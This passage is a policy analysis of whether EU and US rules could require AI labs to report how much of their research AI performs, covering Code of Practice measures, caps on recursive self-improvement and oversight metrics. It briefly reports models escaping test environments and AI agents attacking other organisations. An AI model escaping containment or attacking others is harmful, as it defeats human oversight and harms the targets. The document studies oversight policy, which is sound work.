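The chapter's other relevant provisions concern what companies must write down, and a few of them do require numbers:

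| Provision | What a signatory must do | Does it require a number? |
|---|---|---|
| Measure 1.1 | Estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest risk tier its models have reached | Yes, a time estimate |
| Measure 3.4 | Estimate the probability and severity of each systemic risk | No, a rating such as "moderate" is enough |
| Measure 4.1 | Define risk tiers based on model capabilities | The tiers must be measurable, but the company chooses the measure |
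| Measure 7.1(1) | Describe how the model was developed | No |
| Measure 7.1(2) | Describe how the model has been and will be used, including to develop, oversee or evaluate models | No |
| Measure 7.3(1) | Report all test results relevant to systemic risk | Yes, test scores |
| Measure 7.3(4) | Describe plans for developing the model over the next six months, including with other AI | No |
| Measure 7.5 | Report information about material changes in the risk landscape | No |

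None of these numbers measures the share of research done by AI. Measure 1.1 requires companies to state the assumptions behind their time estimates, so a company whose estimates depended on AI speeding up its own research would have to say so. It could do this in words, without giving a figure.

Measure 7.1(2) is the closest match. It is stronger than it first appears because the chapter's glossary defines "use" to cover the signatory's own use, and "including" to introduce the minimum that a signatory must cover. A Model Report that left out the model's work on other models would therefore fall short of the Code. But a company could meet the requirement by writing that its engineers use the model widely for coding and experiments and that people review important changes, which could be true whether AI did 10% or 90% of the research.

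Even if a company did give figures in its Model Reports, they might not be the ones a regulator wants. If three models led 10%, 8% and 8% of a laboratory's research tasks, each model's report would show a modest figure, and a reader would have to add the three to learn that AI led 26% of the tasks. The figure under Measure 7.1(1) would be different again, because it would be the share of the work on one particular model that earlier AI systems did. A company may combine several models in one report if their risk assessments only make sense together, which would help, but it may also keep them separate.

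Signatories must assess risk throughout a model's life cycle. They run lighter tests at points they choose in advance, such as a stage of training or an increase in the number of users, and a full assessment before the model goes on sale. They must also reassess their whole safety framework every 12 months, or sooner if they have grounds to think it has become inadequate. Such grounds include a material change in how the company develops models that could foreseeably make a risk unacceptable. The rise in Claude's share of Anthropic's research between March and August 2026 was surely a material change. The company initially judges whether that change could foreseeably make any risk unacceptable.

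A signatory must deliver a Model Report by the time it puts the model on the market, and must normally update the reports on its most capable models at least every six months. Two reports six months apart could have shown Anthropic's share before and after most of that rise. But a signatory can skip the update if the model's capabilities, tendencies and access to tools have not changed, even if the signatory has doubled the amount of research the model does. It may also deliver a report up to 15 business days late if it sends an interim version and the AI Office considers it to be acting in good faith. The interim version does not need to describe the model's use.

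The AI Office receives the full report, with redactions only where national security law requires them. Signatories must publicly release a summary only as far as this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk, and they can remove sensitive commercial information from it. The summary must describe the risk assessment's results and the safeguards at a high level, which a company could do without mentioning research automation.

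### The indicators that the drafters removed

Article 56 of the AI Act expressly allows a code of practice to include key performance indicators, and it requires the AI Office to aim for regular reporting against them where appropriate. Earlier drafts of the Code had such indicators, but the drafters removed them before the final version of July 2025. Such indicators track whether companies are carrying out their commitments, so they might never have covered AI-performed research. Still, adding a figure on that research to an existing list of indicators would have been easier than introducing the first indicator will be.

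The Code's separate chapter on transparency does require some numbers. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), companies must document the computing power and energy that each model uses on a standard form. Both have established units, but the share of research performed by AI does not.

During the drafting, companies also objected to frequent reporting, as business groups later did in California. Whether or not these objections had any influence, the final text gives companies several ways to report less often, including the exceptions to the six-month update.

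The Code's drafters stayed close to existing industry practice. *Existing Industry Practice for the EU AI Act's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice Safety and Security Measures* (Stelling et al., 2025) compared the third draft with public documents from more than a dozen companies. For most of the safety measures, it found relevant passages from at least five companies. A relevant passage does not prove that a company would comply, and the paper does not claim that it does. But if future drafters also start from existing practice, the figures that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI now publish could matter more than any legal argument, particularly if the companies agree on a common way to count.

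### Does the Act cover a model that never leaves the company?

These reporting duties concern models that a company sells or is about to sell. A laboratory could instead use its best model only for internal research. Pistillo (2025) considers it an open question whether the Act would cover that model, and gives the arguments on both sides in the legal commentary *Internal Deployment in the AI Act*.

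The Act applies to providers who place a general-purpose model on the EU market. This means making it available there for the first time, by supplying it "in the course of a commercial activity", for money or free. A company does not ordinarily supply things to itself, so this definition may not cover a model used only inside the company that developed it. Pistillo finds some support for a broader reading in the EU's deforestation regulation, which defines similar words to include use in a trader's own business. He also notes that the Commission's guidelines list a model used for "internal processes" among their examples of placing a model on the market.

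The argument is easier for AI systems, the tools that companies build around models. The Act covers a provider that puts a system into service, which includes supplying it for the provider's "own use in the Union". Under Recital 97, if a provider builds its own model into its own system and puts that system into service, the model should count as placed on the market. So if a laboratory gave staff in its Dublin office a research agent built on an unreleased model, the agent would arguably be a system in service in the EU. The model would then fall under the Act, and Article 55 would apply if the model carried systemic risk.

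The next sentence of Recital 97 narrows this considerably by exempting a company's own model when the company uses it for purely internal processes that are not essential for providing a product or service to others and do not affect people's rights. A laboratory would argue that its customers' chatbot runs without the research agent. The Commission could reply that the laboratory needs the agent to develop its next chatbot. That reply would be weak if AI led 2% of the laboratory's research and much stronger if it led 60%. The AI research share would therefore be evidence of whether the Commission has the power to demand that figure, at least for unreleased models. However, "essential" may refer only to what a company needs to deliver its current service, in which case the share would make no difference. Recitals guide the interpretation of EU laws but cannot override their articles, so a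 court would not have to treat either sentence as decisive.

A laboratory could also rely on three exemptions for research. One of these, Article 2(6), excludes models developed and put into service for the sole purpose of scientific research and development. A model that is also used to draft contracts, or is later sold, would not qualify. A model built only to do AI research might qualify, though the Commission could argue that developing a commercial product is not "scientific" research.

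Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development activity on a model before its provider places it on the market or puts it into service. Pistillo reads this as covering work done before internal use, and his reading gives a sensible result when one model helps to build another. If model A runs experiments to improve model B, the exemption covers the work on B while B is unfinished, but it does not obviously cover A, which is already in use.

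The third exemption is in the Act's definition of a general-purpose model, which excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. Read literally, this covers an unreleased model that does AI research, and it may be companies' best argument. The Commission would have to reply that the exemption covers only research on the model itself, or that a model in daily use inside a company already counts as on the market.

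Pistillo notes that it is unclear how courts will interpret "in the Union", so a company might avoid the Act by keeping an unreleased model away from staff in the EU. It might avoid New York's law in the same way.

Lawyers have had a version of this argument since the summer, because some of the models that attacked other organisations were still in testing. According to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), the incidents raised the question of whether the Act covers models that escape a test environment. The Commission has not sounded doubtful. Its spokesperson Thomas Regnier told reporters in September that the Act "is fully enforced" and that the Commission could recall models in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). No court has yet decided the question.

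The gap for AI-performed research is narrower than it first looks. Claude does much of Anthropic's research and is also on sale, so the Code covers its use inside the company. If an unreleased model helped to build one that later went on sale, the report on the second model would have to describe its development. The remaining gap is the case where a laboratory's unreleased models work mainly on other unreleased models, which is also what people worried about runaway progress fear most.

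### A figure in the next Model Report

A company could report the share of its research done by AI in its next Model Report without any change to the rules. The AI Office could also try to require this figure. The drafters wrote that signatories should interpret the Code according to its purpose, especially given the pace of AI development, and that assessing risk will often require them to use at least the "state of the art". If the leading companies already measure how much research AI does, the Office could argue that a company must do the same for its assessment of loss of control to meet that standard.

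The company would have several replies. The measure that concerns research use requires a "description". The requirement for state-of-the-art methods applies to testing, modelling and estimating risks, and the Code lets companies express those estimates in words. The level of detail should also be proportionate to the risk, so a company that considers the risk low has a reason to write less. And if the Office demanded a percentage, it would have to choose the denominator itself, because the Code doesn't specify one.

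A signatory could commit itself to measuring how much of its research AI performs by including that share in its risk tiers. The tiers must be based on model capabilities but can include other suitable metrics, so a company could move a model to a higher tier once the model passed a test of research ability and led half of the company's research tasks. The company would then have to keep measuring the share to know which tier applied. Unlike a blog post, the tier would be part of a framework that the AI Office receives in full.

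This route is available now, and with updates every six months, the AI Office could see figures from several companies by mid-2027. At least one company is likely to include a figure, since Anthropic and OpenAI already publish related ones. Signatories are unlikely to all report the same figure, and the Office is unlikely to penalise a company for describing its research use of AI only in words.

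### Asking for the figure

Article 91 is a more promising basis for a figure, because the Office can write the question itself. It could send every provider of a model with systemic risk the same list of research tasks, define "led", and ask how many of those tasks AI led in a given month. The figures would then be comparable. Meta would have to answer too, even though it never signed the Code. The Office could repeat the question every six months, although it would have to justify each request.

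The information must be necessary for assessing whether the provider complies with the Act, and the request must state its purpose. EU courts have enforced similar limits in competition law. In 2016 the Court of Justice annulled the Commission's demand for information from the cement maker HeidelbergCement because the Commission's reasons were too vague. A request that cited general interest in the speed of AI progress could face the same objection. The Office would do better to explain that it needs the figure to check the loss-of-control assessment that the company must already carry out.

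Companies might also object that they have no such figure and that Article 91 does not oblige them to create one. The Act's wording, "any additional information", leaves this unclear. The objection would be weaker coming from a company that had already published a similar number. The Office could also avoid the objection by requesting the records it needs to calculate the share itself, though it may not have enough staff time to do so.

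The Office has shown interest in the subject. On November 16 it gave the Act's Advisory Forum an overview of recent technological developments that included the automation of AI research, according to Uuk. It sent its first information requests three weeks after its powers took effect, so it could plausibly ask about research automation in the first half of 2027. It will more likely than not ask at least one company for a figure by the end of 2027. It is less likely to ask every company regularly, because it has few staff and they will also have to deal with serious incidents.

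A gentler option would be for the AI Office to publish guidance setting out its view that a good description under Measure 7.1(2) includes a figure, along with a recommended way to calculate it. Signatories accept that they should read the Safety and Security chapter in line with any guidance from the Office. The Office already chairs a Signatory Taskforce, set up to help companies apply the Code consistently, and could work out the method there with the people who would have to use it. Guidance could be ready within six to twelve months. It would not bind a company as the Act does, but a signatory would need a good reason to ignore it. Such guidance seems about as likely as not by the end of 2028, and would probably follow a round of information requests that had shown how differently companies calculate their figures.

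Revising the Code would produce a clearer obligation. Under the Act, the AI Office must encourage the review of codes, and the provision on key performance indicators would be a sound legal basis for requiring a figure. Thirteen independent experts wrote the original over about ten months, while many companies, academics and civil society organisations commented on successive drafts. A revision limited to a few measures might be quicker, but the drafters would have to reopen the arguments about indicators and reporting frequency that companies won last time. Signatories could also reject the new version. A revised Code that requires a figure is possible by 2028, but less likely than guidance.

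### Changing the Act

Only the Act could require a figure from every provider, but the Commission might be able to add that requirement without a new law. Article 53 requires providers to keep technical documentation, and Annex XI lists what it must contain, including relevant information about how they developed the model. The list already includes two quantities, the computing power used in training and the energy consumed. The Commission can amend the annex through a delegated act, a kind of regulation that takes effect unless the European Parliament or the Council of member states objects within three months, or six if either asks for more time.

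The Commission could use this power to add the share of development work that AI performed. Article 53 does not depend on the Code, so Meta would have to document the figure too. Providers send this documentation to the AI Office only on request, so the Office would still have to ask, but no company could reply that it had never measured the share. The Commission may amend the annex only to reflect developments in technology, and AI-performed research is surely one. A company could still challenge the change in court as a major new duty presented as a technical update. It could also object, more narrowly, that the annex concerns the development of a particular model and is therefore a poor fit for a figure on a company's research as a whole.

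Preparing a delegated act, consulting on it and waiting for objections would probably take about a year. The Commission is unlikely to start before it knows what to measure, so an act is improbable before 2028. Still, once a method has worked in guidance, a delegated act may be the best way to make it a duty for everyone.

A full amendment of the Act could do more. Legislators could set a reporting schedule, cover the company's research as a whole and settle whether the Act applies to models that never go on sale. But the original Act took more than three years from proposal to entry into force, and the Commission has recently been trying to ease the rules. In its Digital Omnibus of November 2025, it proposed delaying duties for high-risk AI systems. According to Lawfare, that delay does not directly affect the AI Office's powers over general-purpose models.

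The Commission also has little reason to argue that the Act is inadequate while relying on it against OpenAI and Anthropic. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reported the EU's position that regulators already have the tools they need. The Act schedules the Commission's first general review for 2029. An amendment requiring the figure is unlikely to take effect before 2030 unless a serious incident involving automated research prompts one sooner.

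## Bills and proposals that would require figures

American legislators may settle the question before the EU does. Between November 18 and December 7, 2026, California's governor, a state senator and members of both houses of Congress released plans for governing frontier AI. Several of these plans directly address AI systems that help build other AI systems. A California bill comes closest to requiring a figure on AI-performed research, but the figures it would require are for computing power.

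### Newsom's recommendations

California Governor Gavin Newsom released his AI safety recommendations on November 18, under an executive order he had issued in September. According to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026), independent evaluators would test models at every stage of training, development and deployment, and companies would have to report more about safety incidents. The state could order the immediate shutdown of a dangerous model in an emergency. It could also cap the development and use of recursive self-improvement, here meaning a model's ability to design its own successor "without human input".

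The main proposals do not include a regular figure for AI's share of research, but the proposed cap on research "without human input" would need something like one. The cap would also need a different definition, because as worded it would take effect only after the fully automated research it was meant to prevent had begun. It would have limited nothing at Anthropic in August 2026, when Claude led 26% of the research but fully automated none of it.

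Supporters already describe the proposal in different ways. The governor's office refers to a power to cap self-improvement, while Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal think tank, praised the report for including a ban. To enforce a cap, a regulator has to measure how much self-improvement is happening, whereas a ban requires detecting whether there is any.

California would at least have people who could check a figure. Newsroom America notes that the recommendations build on SB 813, a state law on independent verification organisations, and AB 1405, which creates a registry of AI auditors. But the recommendations have no legal force, and Newsom leaves office in January. AVERI, a nonprofit focused on outside audits of AI companies, urged Newsom to call a special session or use powers the state already has. Existing powers would do little to require a figure, since SB 53 gives no agency clear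 authority to prescribe what companies report about internal use. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on legislation once he takes office.

### The Keeping Human Control of AI Act

Senator Josh Becker, a Democrat from Menlo Park, introduced the Keeping Human Control of AI Act on December 7, the first day of the new legislative session. Attorney General Rob Bonta is sponsoring it with two advocacy groups, Encode and the Secure AI Project. According to The San Francisco Focal's *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026), the bill would make leading developers report publicly every month on their most capable models and show how they divide computing power between safety and capabilities work. Independent evaluators would verify the reports.

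The bill would also limit the share of computing power that a company can devote to recursive self-improvement and impose a waiting period before a new model could help train other models inside the company. The Office of Emergency Services would decide every quarter whether to change the limit or the waiting period.

For anyone who wants figures, Becker's proposal would be a large improvement on SB 53's confidential summaries. Its reports would be public and monthly, and outsiders would check the quantities, which would be set by law. The office would also gain real power over what happens inside a laboratory.

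Becker said the bill would apply to the five laboratories moving fastest, without naming them. SB 53 uses thresholds for computing power and revenue, which a company can check for itself, but "fastest" is harder to check. If it means the quickest rise in test scores, a company could delay testing its best model to avoid being covered. If it means the most automated research, the state would need each company's figure to decide which companies must report it. A sixth laboratory that was automating its research rapidly but had few results yet might not have to report at all. No one has worked out what independent evaluation will cost, either.

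The bill has a companion, and KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026) describes a package that includes a temporary moratorium on self-improving AI, safety standards and emergency shutdown plans. The San Francisco Focal's *California Lawmakers Move to Curb Self-Improving AI with New Oversight Bills* (2026) attributes the legislation to two Bay Area senators. A moratorium would not require a percentage, but it would have to distinguish AI that helps people with research from AI that improves itself. Claude writes over 90% of the code at Anthropic, its developer, so that distinction is hard to make there without some measure of what people still contribute.

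SB 53 lost its audits and public assessments before it passed, which suggests that Becker's bill will also get weaker. The business groups that opposed SB 53 will surely object to monthly public reports. But the politics have changed since 2025, because OpenAI's agents attacked another company in July 2026, and both the attorney general and the incoming governor now want stronger law. The reporting requirement probably has a better chance of passing than the cap, though perhaps with quarterly reports instead of monthly ones. If a governor signed the bill in the autumn of 2027, it would ordinarily take effect in January 2028.

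### How computing power differs from research

A laboratory's report under Becker's bill could stay the same even if AI agents took over all its experiments. For example, a laboratory might use 10% of its computing power for safety and 90% for capabilities in a month when people choose and run every experiment. If agents chose and ran every experiment a year later and the split was the same, the laboratory would again report 10% and 90%.

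The split between safety and capabilities records what the computing power is used for, but doesn't give an AI research share, which is how much of the research AI does. The split is still useful. Anthropic has disclosed that 6% of its research computing went to safety in one week of July 2026, and a monthly series from five companies would show whether that figure was typical and whether it was falling.

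The quantity that the bill would cap, computing power for recursive self-improvement, is closer to AI-performed research, but its size depends heavily on what counts. Take the 900 units that the invented laboratory spends on capabilities:

| Use of computing power | Units | Running total as a share of all 1,000 units |
|---|---|---|
| Running the agents that do capabilities research | 50 | 5% |
| Experiments that those agents chose and launched | 500 | 55% |
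| Experiments and training runs that people directed, using some code written by AI | 350 | 90% |

Under a 20% cap, the laboratory complies if only the agents' own computing counts (5%) and is far over the limit if their experiments count too (55%). Neither figure measures the share of research that AI performs. An agent could design the laboratory's next big training run in an afternoon with negligible computing power, and that might be the most important research of the month. A researcher who then launches the run with one command adds hundreds of units to the human total.

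Efficiency gains distort the comparison over time. If the agents learn to do the same work with 25 units instead of 50, and the laboratory uses the other 25 for something else, the narrow share falls from 5% to 2.5%. A reader would think the laboratory had halved its automated research when it had only made its agents more efficient.

Computing power has the great advantage that machines meter it. A data centre can record which job used which chips and for how long, so an evaluator can recalculate the totals. The share of tasks that AI "leads", by contrast, depends on someone's rating of each task.

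But metering computing power doesn't distinguish safety work from capabilities work. Research that makes a model follow instructions more reliably may make it both safer and easier to sell. When work helped safety and capabilities equally, Anthropic counted it as capabilities work. Suppose a rival spends 6% of its computing power on work that helps only safety and 10% on work that helps both. It could report 6% or 16% as safety work, and it will be tempted to report 16% because the public will read the number as a measure of how responsible the company is. The evaluators could check the arithmetic in either case, but they couldn't call either number wrong without a rule for counting mixed work.

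### What a cap has to measure

To enforce a cap, the Office of Emergency Services would need to know how much computing power a company used for recursive self-improvement, how much it used in total, and over what period. The cap would therefore in practice force companies to measure the computing power they used for self-improvement, even if the monthly reports covered only safety and capabilities and no clause asked for the figure. If Becker's bill passed with its cap intact, this could become the first figure on research automation that an American law required.

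Setting the first cap would be harder than enforcing it, because the office does not know any laboratory's current figure. A 10% limit would severely disrupt a laboratory at 40% and have no effect on one at 2%. A cap chosen without a baseline would be close to a guess, so the office could accept some delay and collect the figure for two or three quarters first.

A cap on a share also lets the total grow. If the limit is 5%, a laboratory with 1,000 units of computing power may use 50 for self-improvement, and one that expands to 2,000 units may use 100. Companies are building data centres as fast as they can, so a legislature worried about the speed of progress might prefer to limit the total used for self-improvement. One worried about oversight would need a different measure, because even a low share of computing power does not show that anybody read what the agents wrote.

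Company leaders have proposed measuring time instead. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), by the chief executive of Anthropic, sets out five principles for legislation, including speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. Parekh (2026) reports in *AI* that Anthropic has voluntarily adopted a 14-day wait before a new frontier model can work on improving the next one, and that Amodei proposes that the law require 60 to 90 days.

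A waiting period before a new model works on its successor is easier to check than the share of research done by AI, because an auditor needs only the dates when the model was ready and when it first worked on the successor. Suppose each model takes 60 days to help build the next, and work on the successor stops during the wait. A laboratory would then produce about six generations a year with no wait, about five with a 14-day wait, and two or three with a wait of 60 to 90 days.

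A waiting period would have a smaller effect in practice because research would continue during it. Last quarter's model could keep doing research while the new one was held back, so AI could lead 80% of the research at a laboratory that complied with the rule. The rule also depends on what counts as a new model, so a company that retrained the same internal system every day, as in Kwon and Casper's example, might never have one. A waiting period could slow a feedback loop, but a government would still need a figure to know how much research had been automated.

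These proposals all belong to the debate about "pacing", or deliberately managing the speed of AI development. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, complains that no one knows what the word means or how a government would carry it out. The figures a regulator would need depend on the definition it adopts. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, define pacing as moderating when AI systems above a specified level of capability are developed. A regulator using that definition would need capability scores, but not figures on how much of the research AI performed.

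### Bills in Congress

Three bills in Congress now offer serious regulation of frontier AI, according to Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*. Under each, a new regulator in the Commerce Department would set up evaluations of advanced models, and the government could block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws. The bills rely more on inspection and approval than on regular figures:

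| Bill | Main mechanism | Limit on AI-performed research | Who checks | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act | Government safety standards and power to block models | Regulator could require limits on capability growth or development inputs, and set levels of human oversight | Government evaluators inside companies | Discussion draft of December 2 |
| MONITOR Act | Licence before release | No direct limit | Independent verification organisations | Announced in the Senate on December 3 |
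| FRONTIER Act | Evaluations, without binding federal safety standards | No direct limit | Independent verification organisations | Revised version, without its first Republican co-leader |

The Safe and Accountable Federal Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence (SAFE AI) Act is the most relevant proposal. Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published an outline on November 19, promising safety frameworks, incident reporting and civil penalties (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). Targeted News Service, which redistributes press releases, dates the draft text to December 2.

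Hashim and colleagues call the bill the first to deal directly with pacing and recursive self-improvement. It would give the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department body that tests AI models, the power to make companies set and keep to limits on how fast capabilities grow, or on "inputs to the development of frontier models". CAISI could also make them "maintain specified levels of meaningful human oversight". They write that CAISI could, in effect, ban fully automated AI research.

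Both powers could lead to requirements for figures. Computing power is plainly an input to development. AI labour arguably is too, in which case CAISI could limit the number of agents working on research or the share of tasks they lead. A "specified level" of oversight could be a percentage, such as the proportion of changes to training systems that a human expert reviews. Limiting the growth of capabilities would require an agreed scale. When METR studied Anthropic, benchmark scores were rising by about 29 points a year. A limit of 20 points a year would have required the company to slow down, but only on the benchmarks that METR happened to use.

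CAISI would have to make these choices after the bill passed, because the powers that Hashim and colleagues quote do not settle them. CAISI could then replace a measure once it stopped being useful, but it might never ask for figures at all. If it did ask but let each company express the bounds in its own terms, one might limit computing power and another the number of agents. Their figures would then be no easier to compare than the ones they publish now.

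The SAFE AI Act would also provide the best way to check a figure. Government evaluators would work inside the companies and test models before both internal and external deployment. An evaluator with access to task records could take a sample of 200 tasks that the company said people had led and check whether they had. Outside auditors could do the same if they got the records, but the evaluators would already be working at the company.

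The bill is still a discussion draft, so a reporting clause could be added fairly easily. When the outline came out, Beyer said that the sponsors were still seeking input from experts in coordination with the relevant committees. The bill has one Republican supporter, Maloy, and Democrats take control of Congress in January. A hearing is therefore likely, but the bill is much less likely to become law, because the president would have to sign it or two-thirds of each house would have to override his veto.

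Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, announced on December 3 according to Targeted News Service, would require approval before a company could release an advanced model. The application could easily include a figure for how much of the model was built by AI. But companies would report that figure only once per release, so it would not cover research done between releases or research that produced models for internal use only.

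Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced the FRONTIER Act, with Representatives Scott Franklin and Lori Trahan among its original cosponsors. According to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), the bill would require model cards (short documents describing a model), risk-management frameworks, independent audits, incident reporting and continuing risk assessments, with heavier duties for larger developers.

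The July text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *The FRONTIER Act* (2026) defines catastrophic risk using the same thresholds as SB 53 and the RAISE Act. As under California's law, a company that judged such a catastrophe unlikely could say so without measuring how much of its research AI performs. Trahan has since revised the bill, and Obernolte has not formally joined the new version.

Representative Ro Khanna's planned Human Control Over AI Act would go further than any of these. Stan (2026), in *'Civilizational extinction risk'*, cites a CNBC report that it would ban self-improving AI until federal safeguards exist, with criminal penalties. American courts can strike down a criminal law that is too vague for people to know what it forbids. If an agent fixed a bug in the code that trains its successor, the engineer who assigned the task might not know whether that was a crime. A numerical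 threshold would not make the ban wise, but it would let the engineer know whether the work was legal.

### Disclosure outside the bills

The federal proposal most directly about AI-performed research is a framework that Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, put forward on October 26. It would require companies to disclose how they use AI to develop new models. DiMolfetta (2026), in *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*, reported that the framework would give the federal government a closer look at AI's role while a federal task force led by Jay Clayton works out the government's relationship with developers.

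Requiring a company to disclose how it uses AI is weaker than requiring it to disclose how much it uses AI. The EU Code already calls for signatories to describe their use of each model in developing others, which a company can do in a few paragraphs. A disclosure requirement from Congress or the task force would yield comparable figures only if officials also set a list of tasks, a threshold for counting a task as done by AI, and a reporting schedule.

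*Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, December 2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by January 31, 2027. These deadlines implement the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments from September.

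An internal control is a rule that a company sets for itself, together with evidence, often a number, that staff follow it. For example, if a person must approve every change to the system that monitors agents, an auditor could check 1,000 changes, find approvals for 940 and report 94%. This figure measures oversight rather than the share of research performed by AI, but it may be more useful to a government worried about unsupervised agents.

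The standards could also have effects beyond the accord if they included a method for measuring AI-performed research. SB 53's clause on national standards and industry best practices could then require large developers in California to address that method in their frameworks. The list of companies includes Meta, which refused to sign the EU Code. But the task force has less than two months to finish, and it will probably keep to controls that companies already have. A figure on research automation is more likely in a second version, if there is one.

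### Advice from a think tank and a developer

In a July 2026 letter, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to support tools for pacing automated AI development. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, responded with 23 recommendations. IFP first recommends that companies and industry bodies publicly share "information relevant to trends and risks in AI R&D automation". Its second recommendation is that Congress legislate transparency about how companies manage the risks of automated research, along with incident reporting, whistleblower protections and published specifications of how models should behave.

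IFP's first recommendation is that companies voluntarily share the trends, and its second is that the law address how companies manage risk. The voluntary approach has some merit, because companies can experiment with measures and drop the bad ones, which is hard to do with a statute. But it places no duty on a company that would rather not publish, and a laboratory with unusually high automation and little supervision has the most to lose by publishing. The second recommendation would need to mention quantities explicitly to avoid repeating SB 53, under which a description of risk management is enough.

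IFP also proposes a budget of at least $84 million a year for CAISI, which would need staff to review any figures the law required.

OpenAI also wants to strengthen CAISI as the government's main institution for evaluating frontier models and "measuring recursive self-improvement". *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a June 2026 commentary from the Institute for Security and Technology, sets out the company's blueprint for federal law. Congress would write the content of recent and pending state laws, including SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, into a federal statute and bar the states from having their own. The blueprint also covers resilience in computing, biological defence and cybersecurity.

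The blueprint's first part would not help create a requirement to report a figure. Neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act clearly requires one, so a federal law modeled on them would have the same gap, and California could no longer fill it. The second part is more promising, but it doesn't specify what CAISI would examine. Like the EU's AI Office, CAISI would need a company's own records as well as tests of its models.

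It is also doubtful that anyone can yet measure the self-improvement loop in which each model speeds up the development of the next. Even METR, with access to Anthropic's internal data, could give only a wide range for the company's speed-up. Figures on how work is divided between people and AI are more practical. Companies already publish several, but these figures lack a common definition, which a regulator could supply.

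### The case for waiting

A legislator might reasonably wait a year or two before requiring figures. The measures are new, the companies that publish them have not agreed on what to count, and a statute could lock in the wrong one. Automation may also matter less than people fear. IFP points out that Anthropic's benchmarks show its recent Mythos models on a new, steeper trend, while Epoch AI's independent tests had shown no recent speed-up as of August 2026.

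Reporting can also change what companies do. If high figures led to a cap, a company would have a reason to classify AI's work as human work, perhaps by having a researcher click "approve" on every task. A company that counted honestly would then face tighter limits than one that did not. IFP itself warns against policies that systematically disadvantage more cautious companies.

These are good arguments against setting a cap now, but weaker ones against requiring reporting. A mistaken cap could stop valuable research or, if the definition were too narrow, allow the work that worried people while officials believed they had it under control. A badly chosen reporting measure takes some staff time and produces a misleading chart, but a regulator can replace it the next year. Confidential filing would also reduce the temptation to distort the figures, at least until a cap is introduced.

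Waiting to require figures, however, loses information that nobody can recover later. The public knows how steeply Claude's share of Anthropic's research rose in 2026 only because Anthropic chose to measure and publish it. If a regulator starts asking in 2028, it will be unable to tell whether AI's share rose suddenly or gradually at companies that kept no such records, making it harder to judge what comes next.

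Most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect 18 months after it became law, according to Hashim and colleagues, who consider this its biggest problem. If Congress passed it in June 2027, which would be quick, those parts would start in December 2028. IFP notes that leaders at OpenAI and Anthropic have estimated that their companies will have fully automated AI research by 2028. They may well be too optimistic, and IFP also cites a slower forecast by METR, in which over 99% of research tasks are automated by 2032. But if the companies' timeline is right, the first required figures would arrive after the automation they were supposed to track.

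Waiting may not produce better measures either. Companies have little reason to agree on a common method while each can publish the number that suits it, and a deadline for the first filing would give them a reason. Leicht makes a similar point about pacing in general, arguing that if people don't work out practical mechanisms now, policymakers will turn to a flawed version later. If a legislature wanted a cap after another incident like July's, it would not wait three quarters for a baseline.

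Reporting also meets most of IFP's tests for early policy. It costs little, it does not slow the spread of existing AI tools, and it is useful even if automated research turns out to be harmless, because the figures would be evidence of that too. It could fail the test against creating an apparatus that officials are likely to misuse. A state office that could see how each laboratory divides its research, and tighten the limits every quarter, would have considerable power over a handful of competing companies. That is a reason to begin with a narrow duty to report, and to require another vote by legislators before the figure becomes a limit.

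## Trade secrets, compelled speech and federal preemption

A state legislature that requires figures on AI-performed research should expect a lawsuit. A developer could argue that the state is taking its trade secrets without paying for them, that it is forcing the company to speak, or that federal law overrides the requirement. Courts have recently considered laws that make companies report drug prices, greenhouse gas emissions and training data, and their rulings suggest how each argument would fare.

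### Is the figure a trade secret?

In California, information is a trade secret if its owner makes reasonable efforts to keep it secret and it has economic value because others don't know it. New York's courts apply a similar test.

A developer would argue that its AI research share has that kind of value. A rival that learns AI leads 60% of a competitor's research knows that the approach works, and can move its own staff and computing power accordingly. Anthropic made a similar argument when it redacted evidence from METR's assessment. But the rival would still have to work out which tasks to automate, with what agents and under what supervision, because a percentage doesn't reveal any of that. A rating for each kind of research task would be the most useful to a regulator, but it would also reveal much more to the rival, so it is the most likely to be a trade secret.

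A company that voluntarily publishes a trade secret loses its property right in it, so Anthropic could not claim secrecy for the 26% it reported for August 2026. It could claim secrecy for next quarter's figure, but after publishing several months of figures it would struggle to show that one more would do serious harm. OpenAI has not published an overall share, and it does not lose its own trade secrets because Anthropic chose to publish. However, OpenAI would have to explain why a number that a close competitor publishes is so valuable.

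The state can collect the figure even if it is a trade secret, but whether the state can publish it is a harder question. Oregon's experience with drug prices shows the risk of letting companies decide. A 2018 Oregon law requires manufacturers to report prices, costs and profits to a state agency, which publishes the reports but must withhold trade secrets unless the public interest requires disclosure. According to the Ninth Circuit's *Pharmaceutical Research and Manufacturers of America v. Stolfi* (2025), manufacturers had claimed 4,865 trade secrets in 1,112 reports by May 2020. The agency had never published any of the claimed secrets. A legislature that wants the public to see the overall share of a company's research performed by AI should therefore require its publication in the statute and protect the breakdown separately.

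### When publication becomes a taking

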